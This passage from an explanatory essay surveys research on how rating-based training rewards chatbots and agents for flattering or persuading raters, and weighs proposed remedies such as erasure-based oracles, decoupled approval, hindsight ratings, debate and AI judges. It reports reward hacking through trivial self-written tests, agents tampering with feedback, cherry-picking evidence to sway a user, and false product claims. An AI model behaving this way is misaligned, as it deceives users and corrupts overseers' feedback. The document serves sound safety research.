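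In a side experiment on the same platform, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a balanced or a favourable account of it. The favourable account shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. An unannounced slant can therefore have a lasting effect when people actually discuss the subject.

A conversation usually has several turns, so experiments with a single fixed message are closer to the case of one reply. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey of more than 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policies moved readers' views by almost 10 points. Labeling the messages as written by an AI or a human expert made no difference. That shift in views isn't directly comparable with the 21 points above,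 which count hypothetical votes. On the five-point opinion scale that Velez and colleagues used, the open conversation moved people by 0.49 points, or about 12 percent of the scale's length.

Effects also depend on the subject. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that conversations of about six minutes moved American voters' support for a candidate by nearly 4 points out of 100. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a review of seven studies in which results varied widely with the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote one message. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that recent models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

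The amount of information in each reply seems to matter too. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. A per-turn objective doesn't limit the speed or length of a reply.

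### Persuasion and ratings

These experiments measure how much a chatbot can change people's opinions when someone instructs it to persuade them. They don't show that training on ratings would teach it to do so. A rating rewards a change of opinion only if the change makes the person like the reply more, and arguing against people's views may well make them like it less. The weak result over eight weeks also doesn't show that slow influence is harmless, because that chatbot was following a fixed instruction to be discreet and hadn't been trained to find out what works over many conversations.

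Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured both persuasion and participants' ratings of the model in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They had 3,996 Americans talk with a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of, and the model argued either for or against it. The model could shift average belief substantially in both directions. Participants rated it as more informative and more collaborative when it argued for the theory, and they also reported more trust in AI. But arguing against the theory produced more very large changes in belief.

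So the replies that changed people's minds most were not the ones they rated highest. Training on these ratings would favour the misleading replies that argued for the conspiracy, but apparently not because they were more persuasive. Participants may have enjoyed having a theory they found plausible taken seriously. Instructing the model to give only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy, and someone outside the conversation can make that fix.

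### When one turn is a long task

So far a turn has mostly meant a short message and a reply. But an AI agent may search, write files and run programs for hours before it answers, all within one turn. If the user rates only the finished work, training credits every action that led to it. A per-turn objective then rewards multi-step plans, including reward hacks.

The coding experiment from Farquhar and colleagues shows the difference. They treated writing the tests and writing the program as separate steps, but a user could ask for both in one message. In their reward, the tests count for a tenth as much as the program. The scores below are invented but use the same weighting.

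| Tests the agent writes | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total for the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Trivial | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 |

Thorough tests earn slightly more reward than trivial ones, 0.10 versus 0.09, if each action earns only its own reward. If the whole turn earns one reward, trivial tests lead to more, 1.09 versus 0.80, because the program passes them more easily. In the actual experiment, ordinary training led the model to write the same easy test ten times. For a list-sorting task, every test used a list already in order, and the program returned its input unchanged.

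An agent can prepare to influence its rater in the same way. Suppose a user asks for a report on whether to buy a company and hints that they want to. Over several hours, the agent could search mainly for favourable sources, abandon a calculation that looks unfavourable, and then write a report in which all the evidence favours buying. Abandoning the calculation brings no immediate reward. The reward comes later in the same turn, when the user rates the report more highly because it is more convincing.

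Lindner told Filan that developers could let an agent work for an hour and then judge its approach, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the result. He would choose the longest step in which the model can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people can't undo. Better tools for overseers could make that step longer. But someone has to judge each step, which takes more work than collecting one rating from the user at the end. Filan also asked how long an AI needs to corrupt its overseer's judgement, and for sycophancy he guessed "not very long".

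## What would remove the incentive inside the turn?

An AI can earn more reward by swaying its rater because the rater reads the reply, reading it changes what they think, and their rating becomes the reward. Developers could score answers automatically with no one reading them, collect ratings before an action takes effect, exclude the reply's effect on the reader from the score, use a different rater, or collect the rating later. Only the first option removes the incentive without a model of the reader's mind, but it requires questions whose answers a machine can check.

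### Scoring an answer that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe an oracle, an AI system that does nothing except answer questions. Their worry is a very capable oracle that talks its users into giving it more control, but the same design works against flattery. Most of the time, the developer ends the oracle's run with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally, at random, the developer hides the answer from everyone, which the paper calls an erasure. An automatic system then waits for the true result and rewards the oracle according to how close it came:

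R = I_E · S(F, o)

Here I_E is 1 if there was an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true value, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)². With this rule, the oracle does best by giving the value it expects F to have if nobody reads the answer. Persuading a reader can't increase the reward, because the reward is zero whenever a person reads the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with fictional companies whose profits depend partly on the oracle's predictions. One company would earn 6 if nobody saw a prediction. If investors and customers see a prediction o, they react to it, and the profit becomes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × o. The table compares the paper's design with an oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its public predictions.

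| When the oracle earns its reward | Best prediction | Profit after people read it | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only when nobody reads the answer | 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| Only when people read the answer | 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |

An oracle rewarded for public accuracy does best by announcing 10.5, because readers' reactions to the announcement make it exactly right. The paper's counterfactual oracle has no incentive to influence readers this way, but its answers describe a world in which nobody has read them. In the experiment, a small neural network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for public ones.

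The design works only if the developer can measure how good an answer was without anyone reading it. Suppose the user with a draft grant application asks what score the funder will give it. During an erasure, the user submits the draft without seeing the answer. The system later compares the prediction with the real score, and flattery would only make the prediction less accurate.

But if the user asks how to improve the draft and the answer is hidden, nobody follows the advice, so there is no improved draft to score. The developer could ask someone to judge the advice instead, but that person would have to read it, which brings the incentive back. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's medical example, asking whether a treatment will work gets a useful answer only if someone tests the treatment whenever the answer is hidden.

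Erasures also have drawbacks. If one answer in a hundred is erased, the oracle learns nothing from the other ninety-nine, and the person whose answer was erased goes without one. That person can't ask a second oracle instead, because the first might then base its prediction on what people will do after reading the second one's answer.

The paper's other design lets people read every answer but limits the oracle to a short list of approved ones. This rules out long manipulative messages but not flattery, since "yes" is enough to flatter someone who asks whether their draft is good.

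A developer can also limit what the system knows about its reader, which leaves the incentive to please in place but gives the system less information for doing so. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages that invited them to agree when they shouldn't, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. The user's own profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, while someone else's profile made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The users in the study were synthetic. Withholding a profile also makes it harder for a model to give advice that suits the person.

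### Answer keys and tests

A developer needs to hide an answer from people only if reading it could change the outcome it is checked against. Reading an answer can't change the solution to an equation or the result of running a program on a fixed test. For such tasks, people can see every answer while the reward comes only from the check. A correct answer then earns the same reward with or without a compliment, so training gives the model no incentive to add one.

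Whether a check removes the incentive depends largely on what it measures. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, rewarding models for actual correctness made them more accurate, while rewarding them for passing two easy tests only made their faulty programs harder to catch.

Automated grading doesn't prevent a model from learning to side with its grader, as o3's training showed. Developers also combine rewards, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o, and a correctness signal doesn't improve the parts of a reply it doesn't measure. A machine can check a calculation in a business plan, but not whether the user should leave their job to pursue it.

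### Rating a proposal before acting on it

Some actions influence the rater only once the system has carried them out. Deleting an error log, for example, can't mislead someone who has to approve the deletion first. MONA similarly relies on judgement made before the results are known. But requiring a person to approve every step slows the system down. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to get much of the benefit without this delay.

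At each step, the system draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other. The rating changes only the probability of the rated action. If the system carries out an action that corrupts the feedback, the corruption affects the next rating, which is usually of a different action.

Suppose an honest step deserves a rating of 2 and a tampering step deserves 1, but tampering adds 10 to the next recorded rating. The system currently chooses each step half the time.

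| Step being rated | Rated after the system carries it out | Average rating under decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2 | 2 + 5 = 7 |
| Tampering | 1 + 10 = 11 | 1 + 5 = 6 |

Under decoupled approval, the system tampers half the time regardless of which step the supervisor is rating, so tampering raises the average rating of both steps by 5. The honest step keeps its true lead of one point. The paper proves the general result, assuming tampering adds the same amount to every rating.

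Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a 3D game where agents collect apples. The game records feedback as the distance between two blocks, so an agent can falsify the feedback by pushing the blocks.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
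| Feedback the agent cannot falsify | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval in the second row is a per-turn objective because each action earns only its own rating. Agents trained this way didn't seek out the blocks, but they did move blocks they came across while collecting apples. The short horizon therefore prevented most tampering, but not the kind that was rewarded immediately. Decoupling reduced tampering to the rate seen in agents that had nothing to gain from it.

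The researchers also tried training a detector to catch tampering and penalizing the agent for it. The agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered in 84 percent of episodes. This is a reason to change the incentive rather than rely on a penalty, and it applies equally to penalizing agreement.

The supervisor in this game was a program trained on the true rewards, so the agents couldn't persuade it. But a chatbot's actions are text, and a person has to read a proposed reply to rate it. Suppose praise deserves a 5, but reading it convinces the user that the draft is strong, which adds 3 points to its rating. Those 3 points appear only when the user rates the praise, not the critique, so they don't cancel out. Praise scores 8 under decoupled approval, as it would under ordinary rating.

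Uesato and colleagues acknowledge such cases. They call actions that raise their own ratings "self-aggrandizing" and say that these actions violate the paper's assumption. They suspect that the guarantee might still hold if the system rarely chose such actions. That helps little with chatbots, many of which often agree with their users before this kind of training begins.

Decoupling could still remove one source of undeserved reward in a chat. Suppose a user reads one reply and then rates a different reply to the same message. If the first reply puts the user in a generous mood, the second gets a higher rating regardless of its content, so training doesn't reward the first for the mood. But a reply that makes its own false claims believable would still get a higher rating for them. The method would help more with agents, as long as the supervisor sees the exact command and not just the agent's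 account of it.

Its main drawback is that supervisors have to judge actions whose results they will never see. The game agents also trained for about 100 million steps, far more than people could rate.

### Scoring as if the reader had not changed

A third approach lets the rater read the reply but leaves the resulting change in the rater out of the objective. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what we want for it and deliberately influencing it can easily cause harm. A person's political beliefs may be an example. Designers would struggle to write a reward for having the right beliefs, so the paper's method removes the incentive to control them.

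In the paper's small example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point because the ice cream has mostly melted by then. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective values each move as if the person were still in the way, so it gains nothing by pushing them and goes the long way.

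For a single reply, the delicate state can be the rater's cognitive state. If that state would have stayed at θ₀ without the reply, the objective is R_θ₀(a), the score the reply would get from a rater still in state θ₀. Misleading praise then does not score higher for convincing the user that the draft is strong.

But this has the same drawbacks as any rating from the earlier state. Praise can still exploit an existing taste, and the critique loses any points it earned by teaching the user something. A designer could treat only some of the rater's beliefs as delicate, but would then have to decide which changes of mind count as learning.

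It is also unclear how to obtain the score, since nobody can read a reply and then judge it from the state they were in before reading it. The developer would need a causal model of the person that covers what the reply changes, how each change affects the rating, and what the person would have thought without the reply. Farquhar and colleagues note that such a causal graph is hard to draw for a real setting, that beliefs are hard to observe, and that deciding what is delicate is an ethical question.

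One approximation is to learn a model of the person's preferences and freeze it, so that later influence on the person can't change the score. Reward models are usually frozen this way while a language model trains against them. But a reward model is trained on ratings that people gave after reading the replies, so it also learns to predict any points the replies gained by persuasion.

Even a perfect objective of this kind removes only the incentive to influence someone. Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. It slowed the drift in users' interests without meaningful harm to accuracy and added less than 15 percent to the training time. But the interests still drifted, as they did even when a recommender chose articles at random, because the simulated users grow more interested in whatever they see.

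The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning side effects are unlikely to harm it. The paper suggests that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because most people can think critically while others try to influence them from many directions. Someone's opinion of their own grant application is probably less stable, since they may hear few other views on it.

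### Ratings given after the outcome

Raters can't be misled about an outcome they have already seen. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares training on immediate ratings with training on ratings given in hindsight. In its main test, a shopper needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has to ask a chatbot which products have it. The shopper's immediate rating reflects how well they expect the purchase to turn out, so the chatbot can raise the rating by raising their expectations.

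Waiting for real purchases would be slow, and letting people suffer bad ones would be unethical. A second model therefore simulates what the shopper does next and the outcome, and the evaluator rates the chatbot after seeing the result. If the developer withholds the conversation from the second model when it predicts the outcome, the chatbot can't gain by distorting the prediction, even if the prediction is sometimes wrong.

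The researchers trained small Llama models on ratings from a larger Llama model that played the evaluator. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the shoppers' decisions fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot said that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. The version trained with hindsight said that no product had 8K resolution.

Then 200 people took part in a study with ten shopping scenarios, 100 using each version of the chatbot. The value of a decision was −1 for a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price.

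| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning how the purchase turned out | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Right after the conversation, people rated the two chatbots almost the same, although one had led them into much worse decisions. A developer relying on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

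Shopping suits this method because product facts, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, are easy to check. Liang and colleagues expect multi-stage processes to need more elaborate simulations. In their study, people who bought nothing learned nothing new before giving their second rating, so a chatbot that wrongly discouraged them from buying a good product would not have lost points for it. The booking assistant trained by Williams and colleagues learned to do something similar.

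Waiting for real outcomes can also restore the incentive that a per-turn objective removes. If a user rates a chatbot's advice on their grant application after three months, the chatbot may have talked to them many times by then. It could have convinced them that the reviewers are biased against bold ideas, so even a rejection would not lower the rating. Similarly, if a developer waits for Bob to judge his first exposure to conspiracy theories in hindsight, Bob gives his score after he has come to believe them.

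Later ratings therefore discourage false claims that events will expose, but they can reward replies that change how the user interprets those events. Simulated outcomes mostly avoid this problem, because the evaluator learns the result without spending months talking to the chatbot.

### Raters who did not ask the question

A developer can also have someone other than the user rate the reply. An independent rater has less reason to enjoy praise for somebody else's draft and may not share the user's misconceptions.

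Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a pattern that fits this in existing comparison datasets. In Chatbot Arena, where users judge their own conversations, the preference for the more validating reply grew from 7.8 percentage points in low-stakes conversations to 16.3 in high-stakes ones. In HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers only imagine that they wrote the request, it shrank from 12.5 points to 2.9. People may want validation most when an important decision is their own, while crowdworkers may become more careful as the stakes rise. But the datasets differ in other ways too, and the analysis did not include training a model on the ratings.

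Independent raters can still be persuaded, as the evaluators were in the experiments by Wen and colleagues. Independent raters may also be biased by the working conditions they share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that sustained strain at work may change what annotators reward, whether or not a reply agrees with the user. Developers often check ratings by whether annotators agree with one another, which would not reveal a bias they all share. Independent raters also know less about the user's circumstances and may have to read private conversations.

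### Raters with a critic

Another option is debate, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers and the rater chooses between them. A misleading argument can still persuade the rater, but the opposing system has an incentive to expose it.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared debate with a single adviser that argues for one answer. They treat the single adviser as a stand-in for ordinary RLHF. Their human experiments had 507 participants in total. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, and the researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the single adviser.

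Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could be chance. When groups voted, with some votes counting more than others, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Debate helped, but people who read one still chose the false statement about two times in five, so a persuasive falsehood would often have earned the reward. The paper also reports that the benefit carries over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, could easily be chance.

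The results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though the fall just missed statistical significance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that, after debates on claims about COVID-19, models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5 percent accurate, compared with 70.1 percent for human judges.

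These studies measure whether judges choose correctly, not what happens when a model trains on their choices. Carro and colleagues cite two experiments on training. Kenton and colleagues found that training with debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. Wells and colleagues found that debate improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability. Success in all four fell as the system under supervision grew stronger.

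People are also hard to help once they have seen the output of an AI they know is usually right, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025). *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested nine kinds of AI assistance for people checking facts. The AI was more accurate than people with any of this help when it was confident in its verdict, but people did better when it was less confident. A developer could therefore use human raters only when the AI is less confident. Raters are least able to tell a good argument from a bad one in those same cases, though, so some of the incentive to persuade would remain.

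### AI judges

An AI judge can read far more than a person and has no pride in the draft under review. But AI judges also give points for wording, and Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI evaluators chose sycophantic replies much more often than people did.

Newer judge models are good at discounting a confident tone but worse at discounting invented citations. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had three models choose between a right and a wrong answer to factual questions. In one test, the wrong answer sounded certain and the right one hesitant. In another, the wrong answer cited invented studies and institutions. The last column shows the results when the researchers warned the judge about such citations.

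| Judge | Correct despite confident wording | Correct despite invented citations | Invented citations, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 78.8% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 71.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 51.0% | 74.8% |

The invented citations left Gemma close to the 50 percent that guessing would give. Yin and colleagues don't report how the judges did on the unaltered answers, so some of the errors may come from not knowing the facts. But the judges did better when warned, which shows that the citations did mislead them. Asking a judge to review its own verdict for bias helped less. Claude often identified a citation as fake and still judged its verdict unbiased. A warning takes almost no effort to add, but the developer has to anticipate the trick, and training may produce others.

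Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, compared verdicts on pairs of replies before and after rewriting them so that the worse reply flattered the user or sounded more assertive. Flattery reversed 8.1 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts and 14.8 percent of o4-mini's. Assertive wording reversed 5.9 and 10.3 percent. Both models are now old. Some of these reversals are also noise, because across all the kinds of bias tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times but from wrong to right 291 times. Some models trained specially as judges did much worse. One reversed 68.4 percent of its correct verdicts when the worse reply sounded assertive.

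Developers may also unintentionally reward agreement when they write a judge's instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus, without mentioning sycophancy, to write grading criteria for 20 values such as empathy and supportiveness. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

The researchers then trained a small Llama model using each set of criteria, and using criteria for the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained towards the 20 values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of test cases, compared with 36.9 percent for the opposite values and 37.9 percent for a neutral judge. The gap between a value and its opposite was largest for supportiveness, at 6 percentage points, and the average gap grew throughout training. The researchers had picked these values because they expected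 them to favour sycophancy. When they chose 20 values at random, some led to more inappropriate agreement than their opposites and others led to less.
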